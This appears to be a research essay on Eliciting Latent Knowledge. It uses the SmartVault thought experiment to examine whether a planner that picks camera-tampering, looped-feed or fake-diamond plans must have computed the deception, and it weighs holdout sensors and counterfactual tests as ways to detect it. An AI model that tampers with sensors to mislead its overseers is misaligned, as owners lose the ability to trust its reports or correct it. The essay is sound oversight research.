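# Whether optimization pressure ensures that a planner computed the harms its plan exploits

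## The diamond, the predictor and the planner

Some AI systems use a learned model to predict the results of many possible plans and a search to pick the plan whose predicted results look best. When people judge those results through cameras and other sensors, a plan can look good because it brings about the outcome they wanted. It can also look good because of sensor tampering, which means making the sensors show a good outcome whether or not it is real.

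Suppose the search selects a plan that works only because it makes the camera footage misleading. According to the selection argument, the search must have computed that the footage would be misleading, since otherwise it would not have selected that plan. If so, a method that got the system to report what it had computed would expose the trick. Otherwise, a system could answer every question truthfully and still give its owners a disastrous plan.

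### One decision in the SmartVault

The usual setting for this problem is a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

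The core of that system is the predictor. It takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and it outputs what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. A person can follow some of these sequences, but many are long lists of actuator commands that people can't interpret. Anyone can still watch the predicted video and say whether the diamond seems safe. The designers train another model to imitate these human judgments, and its rating of the predicted video is the plan's score. The planner is the whole procedure that proposes plans, scores them with the predictor's help and picks one. The part that generates candidate plans is the proposer, which may be anything from blind enumeration to a trained policy.

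Let *o* be the footage so far, *a* a sequence of actions, *P(o, a)* the predicted video and *S* the score of a video. The planner carries out the *a* with the highest *S(P(o, a))* among those it finds. That expression does not include the diamond's actual location.

Now let a robber approach, and let the proposer turn up four plans. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Plan | What would happen in the room | Predicted video | Score |
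|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | 0.02 |
| Bolt the doors in time | The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on pedestal | 0.98 |
| Put a replica on the pedestal | The real diamond leaves the building | Diamond on pedestal | 0.98 |
| Feed old footage to the camera's output | The robber takes the diamond unseen | Diamond on pedestal | 0.98 |

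The planner discards the first plan and has no basis for choosing among the other three. They would tie whatever the numbers, because *S* receives only a video and all three plans give it the same one. Something irrelevant will decide between them, such as the order in which the proposer produced them. Or a plan that replays old footage may score higher, because old footage of a quiet room can look slightly more reassuring than live footage of a room under attack. And if stopping a skilled robber is hard while replaying a recording is easy, a wide search may find many more bad plans than good ones.

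An obvious remedy is to add more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but did not want to rely on it, partly because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the system meant to protect it. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a more extreme case, a room in which tiny machines have replaced every object with a fake. Someone who cracks an egg there hears the right sound and sees a yolk because the machines produce both on demand. Running a new experiment afterward may also fail if the plan has compromised the instruments that would record the result. The Center offered these as possible failures without estimating how likely they are, so they do not show that extra sensors are useless in practice, only why one might want another source of information about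 the room.

### Latent knowledge and the two reporters

That other source is the predictor itself. To predict correctly what the camera will show under the plan that replays old footage, the predictor apparently had to take the replay into account. Christiano and colleagues describe it as "knowing" (their quotation marks) about the tampering. They use the term latent knowledge for information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report that information truthfully.

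To make this concrete, Christiano and colleagues assumed a predictor that makes its predictions with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. One variable might stand for the voltage on a wire, another for whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor sets the variables for the actions and the footage so far to their known values, works out the probabilities of all the others, and uses them to predict the future video. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, some of those probabilities must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues did not expect real neural networks to be this orderly, but they used the example as a test that any satisfactory method should pass.

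The designers then attach a reporter to the predictor, which draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens. They hope it will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow. Two quite different reporters would pass this training.

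A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what occupies each point in space, while a person uses coarser descriptions such as "inside the vault" or "inside the robber's pack." The translator finds the diamond's location and checks which human description covers it. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would believe. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the translator answers no for both the replica and the replayed footage, while the simulator answers yes for both and so adds nothing to the score the planner already had.

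Christiano and colleagues also wrote the two reporters as code for a much simpler world, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor follows individual cells, while the humans see only counts of live cells over large blocks of the grid and infer from these the presence of moving and stationary objects. To say whether an object is at a given place, the translator looks up the cell pattern that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories containing that pattern there. The simulator turns the histories into counts and then infers what a human would infer from them. The two reporters would therefore compute different things even if their answers agreed.

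The two reporters give the same answers to the training questions, because these cover easy cases in which people's beliefs are correct. They therefore score equally in training, unless the people who supplied the answers made a mistake. In that case the simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistake.

In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the translator and the simulator give different answers. A robber repeatedly tries to slide a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the undisturbed room, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. The first nine attempts leave a visible trace, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing odd. The room is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, and the translator's answers hardly change, but the simulator's answer flips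 from "stolen" to "safe." One contestant had proposed to exploit this difference by penalizing reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. The Center objected that some predictors might store facts as something like sentences, so that inserting the word "not" would barely change the state but would describe a very different world. The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, but it also had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals.

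Christiano and colleagues limited the problem to questions with unambiguous answers, and called this version narrow ELK. A robber who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has plainly stolen it. The case of someone who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years is less clear, and a solution does not have to settle it. But the model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another available answer, and it must predict about as well as before and take about as long to run. They offered informal criteria for "knows" but no definition, arguing that nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew in the failures they had found so far.

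The restriction leaves out some real harms. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven because tiny machines in his neurons nudged him toward it. A person would attribute the choice to chance, and narrow ELK accepts that answer even though the predictor may have modeled the machines in detail. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in Bob's head produces the word "Paris," it would be plainly false to say that he remembered it from school, and a solution must not say so. The owner of the vault can therefore hope for a warning when the ordinary explanation of a scene is false, but not for an account of everything strange that contributed to it.

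### Harms that nobody computed

A translator has only the predictor's state to work from. If the predictor never computed that a plan harms someone, even a perfect translator will leave out the harm, and it will do so without misreporting the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this in passing when they note that if a human operator tampers with the vault in a way the predictor fails to recognize, the direct translator "would also answer incorrectly."

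A predictor can predict the video correctly without computing what causes it. Suppose a plan sends a surge of current through the building. The predictor computes that the surge will jam the doors and keep the robber out, so it predicts a diamond on screen. In reality the doors open, but the surge also freezes the camera on its last good frame. The screen shows a diamond, as predicted, but for a reason the predictor did not compute. Christiano and colleagues argue in a note that a predictor which correctly foresees normal-looking footage after a hack must have identified the weakness that the hack exploited, though they add that the argument has subtleties. The argument is persuasive for a predictor that is repeatedly right about many different hacks, but a single correct prediction can be luck.

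The predictor may also be wrong about the video itself. In *model-based* planning, a system optimizes its behavior against a learned model of its surroundings, and a known weakness is that the optimization shapes behavior to exploit errors in the model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this planner overfitting. In the SmartVault, such a plan might score 0.98 only because the predictor is wrong about how the door locks work. The search would have strongly favored the plan because of that error, and no reporter attached to the predictor could reveal it. The owner would at least find out afterwards, since the camera would show an empty pedestal, whereas successful tampering leaves the footage looking fine.

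Other harms don't affect the footage at all. Christiano and colleagues write that once the predictor has its predicted video, it has "no reason to think further." They were discussing the order in which a predictor computes things, but the remark also applies to these harms. If bolting the doors also cuts the power to a clinic down the street, and the clinic never affects what the camera shows, nothing in the predictor's training rewarded it for working out that the clinic would lose power.

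### Where the knowledge might sit

So far the predictor has been the only candidate for holding the knowledge, and it is the natural one in the simplest version of the SmartVault. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing the planner as a brute-force search that tries action sequences one after another. Such a search proposes plans without representing what they do. If any part of the system represents the fact that a plan blinds the camera, it is the predictor, while it evaluates that plan.

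More capable planners guide their search, for example with a policy that has learned which actions tend to work, or with a learned estimate of how promising a half-finished plan is. Each of these is a trained model that could hold latent knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would want to solve ELK for each of them. The policy might have learned that commands to a certain cable stop the camera from updating, while the predictor has learned only that the diamond stays on screen after such commands. A reporter attached to the predictor would then miss the tampering, although the planner as a whole had the information. Some systems have no separate predictor. An agent trained directly by trial and error goes straight from observations to actions, and Christiano and colleagues mean the problem to cover such agents too. They also allow for a predictor that builds and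 trains a smaller model while making a prediction. The knowledge might then be in the smaller model, where a reporter trained on the larger one couldn't reach it.

How these models were trained also matters. Suppose a policy was trained over many simulated nights, and on some of them it happened to send commands that froze the camera. Those nights scored well, so training made the commands more likely, until the policy sent them whenever a robber appeared. The commands became a habit because they froze the camera, but each training step needed only the score and the actions that earned it, so the finished policy may contain nothing that represents a frozen camera. A reporter attached to the policy reads its internal state on the night in question, which doesn't include the history that explains the habit.

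## The argument that the harm must have been computed

Training could teach a policy to freeze the camera without the policy computing the consequences, because the simulated building supplied the result of every attempt. A planner that searches on the night itself has no building to experiment on and can test its plans only on the predictor. If the selection argument holds for such a planner, the predictor must have computed the effect of any camera trick that makes a plan look good.

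Christiano and colleagues use one version of the argument to explain what accurate prediction requires and another to explain how unlikely a false scene is to look normal, but they never set the argument out step by step.

### What accurate prediction requires

One plan feeds old footage to the camera's output, so that after the switch the picture depends on the recording instead of the room. A predictor that missed the switch would still derive the picture from the room, where a robber is lifting the diamond, and would predict an empty pedestal. The predictor in the example predicts a diamond, which is why Christiano and colleagues describe it as "knowing" about the tampering, though they offer this as the intuitive reading of the scenario and don't prove it.

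The inference is good only if the room and the recording would give different pictures. Let *R* be the picture the room would produce and *F* the picture on the recording. Let *t* be 1 if the switch has taken place and 0 if it hasn't, so that the output is *R* when *t* = 0 and *F* when *t* = 1. If *R* and *F* differ, even someone who has both pictures needs to know *t* to say which will appear. If they are the same, *t* doesn't affect the output, and a correct prediction is no evidence that the predictor worked out *t*.

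A predictor that missed the switch could therefore still be right on a quiet night, but on the night of a robbery it would be wrong unless a second mistake, such as predicting that the robber would fail, happened to cancel the first. The inference is strongest, and the owner needs it most, when the tampering conceals something.

The structure of the Bayes net supports the inference, because tampering can change the predicted video only by changing the probabilities of other variables. But a messier predictor might use simple heuristics and correlations, and a correlation can produce the right video without any variable that represents the tampering. Even for the Bayes net, Christiano and colleagues claim only that the tampering must show up "somehow" in the joint distribution, which could mean a slight shift in many variables rather than a large change in one.

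They use the inference again, for a different purpose, in their note about hacked cameras. There they consider a training method in which a human operator hacks the camera through a software flaw and then labels the episode truthfully, while other people only watch. The hope is that this would favor the translator, because a reporter that imitates the people watching would miss the hack. They reply that if the predictor found the flaw, a reporter doing its best to reason in human terms would find it too. They refer to a later section for the subtleties, but that section is about how much computation a reporter needs. They do not further defend the step from normal footage to a known flaw.

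As it stands, that step is too strong. Suppose the predictor's training data show the same operator fooling the camera on 99 nights out of 100. It can then predict normal footage tonight from that record, without having found the flaw. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar possibility about attackers in general, that an AI might reason abstractly about an adversary without being able to reason concretely about any of the actions the adversary considered.

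Such a predictor still predicts that tampering will occur, and that is enough for the owner, who can reject the plan because the footage will be false without understanding how it is faked. And the shortcut isn't available when the plan is a list of actuator commands and no skilled operator is involved, so the predictor has to predict the picture from the commands themselves.

### Why a convincing false scene is rare

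Christiano and colleagues list ways in which footage could show safe, healthy people even if the people are not safe. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera may point at a moving picture, automata, or actors trained to look happy. Each of these breaks the usual connection between a scene and its image, so the image could be almost anything. A screen in front of the lens could as easily show static or a car chase as people going about their ordinary business. The image looks normal, they write, only because "someone somewhere did additional work."

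The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how many details have to be right in footage of a diamond. Millions of pixels have to form the right pattern, cameras at different angles have to agree, and the image has to stay the same from frame to frame. If the diamond stays put, all of this happens because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the images match because the robber studied the original and built something that reflects light in nearly the same way. The explanation changes even if the copy is exact to the last atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap is an enormous disturbance, and the atoms end up in the same arrangement only because the robber planned it that way.

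The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* applies the point to predictors. A predictor normally predicts coherent sensor readings because it predicts that the sensors reflect a coherent world. When the sensors are tampered with, it predicts coherent readings because someone designed them to be coherent. The Center hopes that this difference in mechanism (the reason a predictor produces a particular output on a given input) will be detectable inside the predictor, but concedes that it may not be. A predictor might predict the right footage in both cases without distinguishing between them, much as a simple test for prime numbers also passes certain composite numbers.

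Christiano and colleagues come closest to stating the selection argument in a passage about influencing people. In their example, a marketer who wants the world to make more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later someone who saw it decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends much of their time making them. Almost no other advertisement would have had that effect on this person. Such manipulation is "rare by default" because it requires selecting actions very carefully, which the manipulator can do only by understanding the long-term consequences of many possible actions. The same reasoning applies to cameras. Few command sequences produce a convincing false picture, so whatever selected one must have had some way of telling what the sequences would do.

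"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" draws a different lesson from the advertisement. It places subtle manipulation outside narrow ELK, so it doesn't propose asking the AI about it. It proposes instead to compare the many futures that looked equally acceptable beforehand and to distrust a conclusion that the person reaches in only one of them. It also describes how this could go wrong. Suppose people think clearly in only a narrow range of atmospheres and slowly go mad in all the others. The comparison would then count against the only people who were still sane, because the ordinary atmosphere would be the exception. Rarity alone doesn't reveal deception, since plans that really protect a diamond from a skilled robber may be as rare as plans that only make it look safe, or rarer.

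It also matters who the "someone" is. A robber who builds a replica does the additional work. But when a blind search finds the commands that replay the right stretch of film, nobody has designed the result. Any computation that fitted the picture to what the evaluator looks for took place while the planner was scoring the plan.

### Three premises

Both versions fit the same pattern. Take the harm to be that the footage misleads whoever evaluates it.

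- Dependence: the plan scored well only because of the harm.
- Sensitivity: the score therefore varies with whether the harm comes off.
- Representation: a computation that varies correctly with a fact has computed that fact.

If all three premises hold, the planner computed that the footage would mislead. Dependence describes the kind of case at issue. Accurate prediction and the rarity of convincing fakes both support Sensitivity, but they give little support to Representation, which both versions of the argument assume.

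The argument applies only to harms that the plan's score depends on. It does not cover incidental harms, which accompany a plan without helping its score. It also does not cover plans that score well only because the predictor is wrong, as in planner overfitting, because no misleading footage ever appears. It covers the false footage but not necessarily the theft, because the replay would score 0.98 whether or not the robber then took the diamond.

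The word "therefore" in Sensitivity depends on an unstated assumption. The predictor receives only the footage so far and the proposed actions, neither of which states whether the tampering will succeed, so its score can vary with success only through differences in those inputs. Suppose a near copy of the replay plays a clip from the wrong time of day, so that sunlight falls on the pedestal at midnight. The near copy would fool nobody. If the predictor predicts the sunlight, the near copy scores badly and Sensitivity holds. If it ignores lighting, the near copy and the replay both score 0.98, although only the replay would work.

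So as a claim about what happens in the building, Dependence implies Sensitivity only if the predictor is also right about the failures close to the chosen plan. One could instead define Dependence as a claim about the score itself, but it would then rest on the same assumption about the predictor.

Representation is the easiest premise to doubt. A bathroom scale shows a higher number after a large dinner, so its reading varies correctly with whether its owner has eaten, yet no part of the scale computes anything about dinner. Christiano and colleagues ask for more in their informal criteria for what a model "knows." One criterion is that the model's output does much better than it would have if the fact were otherwise, which is close to Sensitivity. Another is that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that the model performs better because of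 that correlation. They treat meeting all the criteria as strong evidence of knowledge. The internal feature is a separate condition, so the criteria don't support Representation's inference from the output's behavior to that feature.

### Thirty bits of selection

Counting plans shows how much the search must determine and how much it can leave undetermined. In an example with invented numbers, the SmartVault can carry out 2⁴⁰ plans, about 1.1 trillion. Of these, 2¹⁰ fake the camera feed convincingly and 2⁵ protect the diamond. Both kinds produce the same reassuring video, and every other plan produces a video that looks bad. The planner scores all the plans and picks at random among those with the top score.

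| Plans that remain | Number | Information needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 2⁴⁰ | None |
| Plans whose predicted video looks good | 2¹⁰ + 2⁵ = 1,056 | About 30 bits |
| Plans that protect the diamond | 2⁵ = 32 | About 5 bits more |

One bit is the information needed to cut a set of possibilities in half. Getting from a trillion plans down to 1,056 takes about 30 halvings, so selection by score supplies about 30 bits. This is one way to measure the optimization pressure on the plan. The pressure is considerable, because a plan drawn at random would have about one chance in a billion of scoring high enough to be among the 1,056.

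The planner uses all 30 bits to separate good-looking plans from the rest, so the search leaves the ratio of convincing fakes to plans that protect the diamond unchanged at 32 to 1. The planner therefore picks a fake 1,024 times out of 1,056, or about 97% of the time. To do better, it would need the five bits in the last row of the table, which the score can't provide.

A larger search doesn't help. If the proposer drew 2³⁰ plans at random, the planner could expect to find one convincing fake and would probably find no plan that protects the diamond. With 2³⁵ plans, it could expect to find 32 fakes and one that protects the diamond. If fakes scored even slightly higher than plans that protect the diamond, a search through all the plans would pick a fake.

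Someone who knew these counts could bet on a fake at odds of 32 to 1 without looking inside the planner. But the counts only describe plans in general, so the owner couldn't use them to pick out the 32 good ones.

Changes to the building can make a good-looking plan less likely to be a fake. The Alignment Research Center considers making sensors so robust that randomly generated actions would hardly ever tamper with them successfully. It thinks this is much easier than making them robust to a powerful AI. Suppose better cameras cut the number of convincing fakes from 1,024 to one. A random good-looking plan would then be a fake only about 3% of the time, even though the score still couldn't distinguish the fake from the real thing. So a planner can be fairly safe without having computed which of its plans are fakes, but only if the plans are random. The Center notes that any policy which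 proposes coherent actions would tend to make successful tampering more likely along with real success, and simple counts would then no longer give the odds.

### Convincing fakes and botched ones

A defender of the selection argument can reply that the count makes the wrong comparison, because even if fake and real protection get the same score, convincing fakes must still score differently from botched ones.

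Suppose, with one more invented number, that 2³⁰ of the plans (about a billion) interfere with the feed in some way, and that only 1,024 of them do so convincingly. The others play a clip from the wrong time of day, leave a visible jump where the recording begins, or show a stopped clock. Narrowing the full set of plans to the convincing fakes takes 30 bits. Ten of these bits narrow it to the plans that interfere with the feed, and the other 20 narrow those to the convincing ones.

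Those 20 bits must have a source. If the predictor gave the same spotless video for every plan that interferes with the feed, the planner would be choosing at random among a billion plans and would find a convincing fake about once in a million tries. Luck can't explain how a planner with a blind proposer keeps finding fakes that work, so the predicted video must depend on details such as which clip is playing and how it joins the live picture. This fills the gap in Sensitivity, because it gives a reason to think the predictor is right about the failures close to the chosen plan.

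The reply has limits. One success might still be chance, as Christiano and colleagues suggest in a note about a human operator who hits on an attack beyond human understanding. A trained proposer might also generate only fakes that work, so there would be no botched ones for the score to filter out. The evidence is also hard to gather, because the owner doesn't notice a convincing fake. Engineers could gather it in a test vault where they can walk in and look at the pedestal, but the owner of the real vault can't count the successes of a planner that deceives people well.

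Suppose the defender is right that the planner's score depends on the details of the tampering. The planner might use either of two predictors. One keeps a variable for the source of the picture, with the values "lens" and "recording," and uses it to generate the image. The other has learned many direct rules linking patterns of commands to patches of the image, so that one command darkens a corner and another moves the hands of the clock. Both predict sunlight at midnight if a plan plays the wrong clip, and both lead to the same score for each of the trillion plans, so the scores are equally sensitive to the tampering. But only the predictor with the source variable contains a quantity that takes one value for replays and another for plans that leave the camera alone. A reporter could turn that quantity into a warning, but it might have nothing to translate in the predictor with direct rules.

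The more varied the fakes are, the less likely the direct rules are. A thousand clips, a thousand starting points and a thousand lighting conditions make a billion combinations. A network that is right about combinations absent from its training data probably hasn't memorized a rule for each, and keeping track of where the picture comes from may be the simplest way to get them all right. The 30 bits don't establish this judgment about what training tends to produce, because they concern which plans score well, not how the predictor arrives at the scores.

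Even a predictor that marks the picture as a recording might hold no information about the diamond. While the recording supplies the picture, events in the room don't affect the predicted video or the score, so the predictor doesn't need to work out whether the robber got in. A truthful reporter could then tell the owner that the footage is old, but not where the diamond is. The owner could still reject the plan because the footage is old.

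## Harms a plan exploits and harms that merely accompany it

The owner can reject the replay because the footage is old, but a plan can also do harm that has nothing to do with its footage. The selection argument covers a harm only if the plan scored well because of that harm, which is the Dependence premise. A counterfactual test defines "because" here. The test removes the harm from the events that the plan would bring about, keeps the plan and the other events the same, and recalculates the picture and its score. The plan exploits the harm if the score falls, and the harm is incidental if the score stays the same.

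Let *W* be everything that would happen in and around the building under the plan, *W − h* the same events without the harm *h*, and *V(W)* the video that *W* would produce. The plan exploits *h* if *S(V(W − h)) < S(V(W))*.

Suppose that an engineer with a complete model of the building applies the test and supplies the description of the building that goes into *W*. Suppose also that the predictor is right about the video of the chosen plan. Whether the plan exploits a harm is then a separate question from whether the predictor computed it. If the description were the predictor's, nobody could remove a harm that the predictor didn't represent, so every exploited harm would be represented by definition and the selection argument would be circular.

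### Five plans for the vault

Five plans show how the test works and where it runs into trouble.

- **Looped feed:** the camera's output repeats old footage while a robber takes the diamond.
- **Fake diamond:** a robber swaps the diamond for a replica.
- **Cautious robber:** a robber first fixes the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and steals only if he can do so unseen.
- **Fumes:** a gas drives the robber away, but it leaks into the houses next door and injures people there.
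- **Two hacks:** the feed loops, and a screen in front of the lens also shows the undisturbed room, so either trick alone would have been enough.

All five score 0.98. The table shows the score after the engineer removes one harm, again with invented numbers.

| Plan | What the engineer removes | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped feed | The loop | 0.02 | Exploited |
| Looped feed | The theft | 0.98 | Incidental |
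| Fake diamond | The replica, with the real diamond still gone | 0.02 | Exploited |
| Fake diamond | The theft, with the replica still on show | 0.98 | Incidental |
| Cautious robber | The tampering, with the diamond still gone | 0.02 | Exploited |
| Cautious robber | The theft | 0.98 | Incidental |
| Fumes | The neighbors' injuries | 0.98 | Incidental |
| Two hacks | Either hack alone | 0.98 | Incidental |
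| Two hacks | Both hacks | 0.02 | Exploited |

To predict whether the robber leaves, the predictor may have to compute how fast the gas escapes through the vents, because a leaky room holds less of it. But it doesn't need to compute what happens to the gas outside, since nothing on camera depends on who breathes it there.

In the fake diamond example, the test result depends on what replaces the harm. If the engineer removes only the replica, the real diamond is still in the robber's bag, so the pedestal is empty and the score collapses. If the engineer undoes the whole swap, so that the real diamond never left, the picture looks as good as before and the swap appears incidental. The test therefore has to change one thing at a time, which is why the replica and the theft have separate rows.

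Changing one thing at a time gives the wrong answer for the two hacks, however. Neither hack seems to matter, although the plan scores well only because the picture is false. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses a similar case. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and either death would be reason enough for him to do it. He would still plant the bomb if he knew that one of them, whether Rufus or Sibella, was about to die anyway. So neither death on its own makes a difference to his decision, yet he intends both.

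Their solution is to consider sets of outcomes and keep only those with no superfluous members. In the vault example, a harm is exploited if it belongs to a set whose removal lowers the score, provided that removing only part of the set would not. The loop and the screen form such a set. The neighbors' injuries are excluded because adding them to the set would change nothing.

This repairs the definition but weakens the selection argument. Once a predictor has computed that the feed is looping, it can predict the video without computing the screen, because the screen no longer affects the video. The predictor may therefore never have computed the screen, even though the screen is an exploited harm. At most, the argument shows that the predictor had a basis for predicting that one trick or the other would work. An owner may learn nothing by asking whether there is a screen in front of the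 lens, and would do better to ask whether the picture comes from the room.

### The robber who waits to be sure

Christiano and colleagues invented the cautious robber as a counterexample to one method of training reporters. The method favors reporters that rely on facts the predictor computes early, since the predictor would normally compute where the diamond is before it computes the picture. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that later rips. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while a simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will reveal it.

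With the cautious robber, the order is reversed. Once he has tampered with the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, although he may or may not take it. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop at this point and say the diamond is safe. It would only need to look for an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or a person will believe it is.

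The predictor can stop at the same point, because the rest of the video no longer depends on the robber's decision. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, an online post about detecting sensor tampering, makes the same observation about a thief who can copy the diamond's appearance perfectly. The sensor readings are identical whether or not such a thief takes the diamond, so the predictor may never calculate which happens. A solution might then have to extract the predictor's model of the world and carry out the missing calculation, rather than only translate what the predictor has already computed.

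The cautious robber also raises a difficulty about the tampering itself. In the table, the diamond stays gone when the engineer removes the tampering. This robber, however, steals only if he can go unseen, so without the tampering he would leave the diamond on its pedestal, where a working camera would show it. If the engineer lets the robber respond in this way, the score stays at 0.98. A predictor that had learned the robber's rule could therefore predict a reassuring picture without computing whether the tampering succeeds, because successful tampering makes the camera show a diamond whatever he does, and he leaves the real one in place if the tampering fails.

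The same problem arises in theories of causation. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken anyway. They use a definition by Halpern and Pearl that counts her throw as a cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. Likewise, holding the theft fixed in the vault example makes the tampering a cause of the reassuring picture.

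That is the right way to find out what produced the picture on a particular night, but it is a poor guide to what the predictor had to compute, because a predictor can use its knowledge of how the robber would respond. So even in the row of the table where the tampering counts as exploited, the predictor may not have established that the tampering would work. It must have done so if the robber would steal in plain view, because then the picture depends on whether the tampering works.

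### A camera that the score leaves out

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes a check that relies on the fact that the planner does not optimize for anything its score omits. The designers install extra sensors, called holdout sensors, and train the predictor to predict their readings too, but keep those readings out of the score. Before carrying out a plan, they compare the predicted readings of the holdout sensors with those of the ordinary ones. If the predictions show a diamond on the main camera and an empty pedestal on a hidden camera, something is wrong with the plan.

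Let *Q(o, a)* be the predicted video from the hidden camera. The score *S(P(o, a))* does not include *Q*, so a plan that fools only the main camera scores the same as one that fools both. If fooling the hidden camera uses up resources that could make the main picture slightly better or more reliable, the planner will choose a plan that fools only the main camera.

But a tie doesn't guarantee that the hidden camera shows the truth. One commenter on the post imagined a screen placed some distance from two cameras to fool one of them. The screen could easily fool the other as well, although no part of the search favored that. Another commenter added that the danger grows with the number of cameras in the score, because the easiest way to satisfy a whole grid may be a counterfeit diamond, which also fools the few cameras that the designers held out. This second commenter expected the check to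 work best with a kind of data that the score ignores, perhaps the reading from a scale under the pedestal.

In the earlier count, 1,024 of the 1,056 plans with a reassuring video were fakes and 32 protected the diamond. Suppose 960 of the fakes alter only the main camera's feed and the other 64 use a replica. A plan drawn at random from the 1,056 then sets off the alarm about 91% of the time. But if the designers make the hidden camera part of the selection, by throwing out every plan that sets off the alarm and letting the planner choose again, 96 plans remain, and 64 of them are fakes.

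A commenter made this point about redesigning the system after an alarm, and concluded that the check could be used only once, to learn that the designers had failed to solve ELK. The post's author agreed. Someone else thought the evidence from the check would weaken gradually over several rounds. In the numerical example, a single round cuts the share of fakes from 97% to 67%, which is an improvement but not enough to justify trusting the next plan.

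Holdout sensors are also less useful against a thief, who has his own reasons to avoid notice on every camera. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests checking a detail the thief doesn't know about, such as a tiny flaw in the diamond. If the flaw disappears from the predicted footage, the diamond shown is probably not the original. A thief who knows every detail can defeat this check too.

The proposal also bears on the selection argument, because it could lead the predictor to compute harms that the planner doesn't exploit. Under the looped feed, the predictor can get the main camera right without working out whether the robber takes the diamond. Working that out would help it predict the hidden camera, which will show the pedestal. Similarly, computing where the fumes go would help it predict a gas detector in the neighbors' garden. The predictor would compute these harms because the designers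 trained it to predict more, so the choice of plan would not be evidence that it had computed them.

### Means and side effects

Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bombers who are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber wants the deaths in order to weaken the enemy's resolve, so the plan would fail if every civilian survived. The tactical bomber is attacking a military target and foresees the deaths without wanting them, so that plan could still succeed if no civilians died.

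This is the counterfactual test applied to people, but people may or may not foresee an incidental harm. The tactical bomber, for example, knows that civilians will die. A predictor may likewise have computed an incidental harm for some other reason, and a truthful reporter could then warn the owner about it.

Means are hard to distinguish from side effects when a harm is closely tied to something useful, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Foot describes potholers trapped in a cave as floodwater rises. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that his death would be merely a foreseen consequence of blowing him up, since they only need a clear way out. Foot uses the story to show how odd the doctrine would be if it allowed this excuse.

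Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes a more general worry, shared by Bennett and several other philosophers, that what looks like an intended harm often turns out to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen harm attached. One could say that even the terror bomber needs the enemy only to believe that the civilians are dead.

The planner needs only the right picture from the camera. When a plan loops the camera feed, it uses the fact that the camera's output comes from a recording. Whether the recording misrepresents the room doesn't affect the score, and the owner can reject the plan either way. When a plan leaves a fake diamond, it uses the fact that something on the pedestal reflects light as the diamond did, which is also true when the real diamond is there. The owner therefore needs the predictor to have computed something more, such as the robber's hand swapping one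 object for another. The predictor may well have computed the swap to work out what would be on the pedestal, but the counterfactual test doesn't show that it did.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, responds to the problem of closeness by widening the class of harms that are especially hard to justify. The class includes harm that comes to victims because someone deliberately involves them in a plan, even if the harm itself is of no use. On this view, the potholers can't excuse themselves, because they mean to do something to the fat man that will kill him. One could make a similar case about the owner of the vault, who loses the diamond because the plan works through what the owner sees. This may be a better account of what is wrong with deceiving people, but it doesn't help the selection argument, because a search that gains nothing from the loss of the diamond doesn't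 need to compute it.

### What a formal definition can settle

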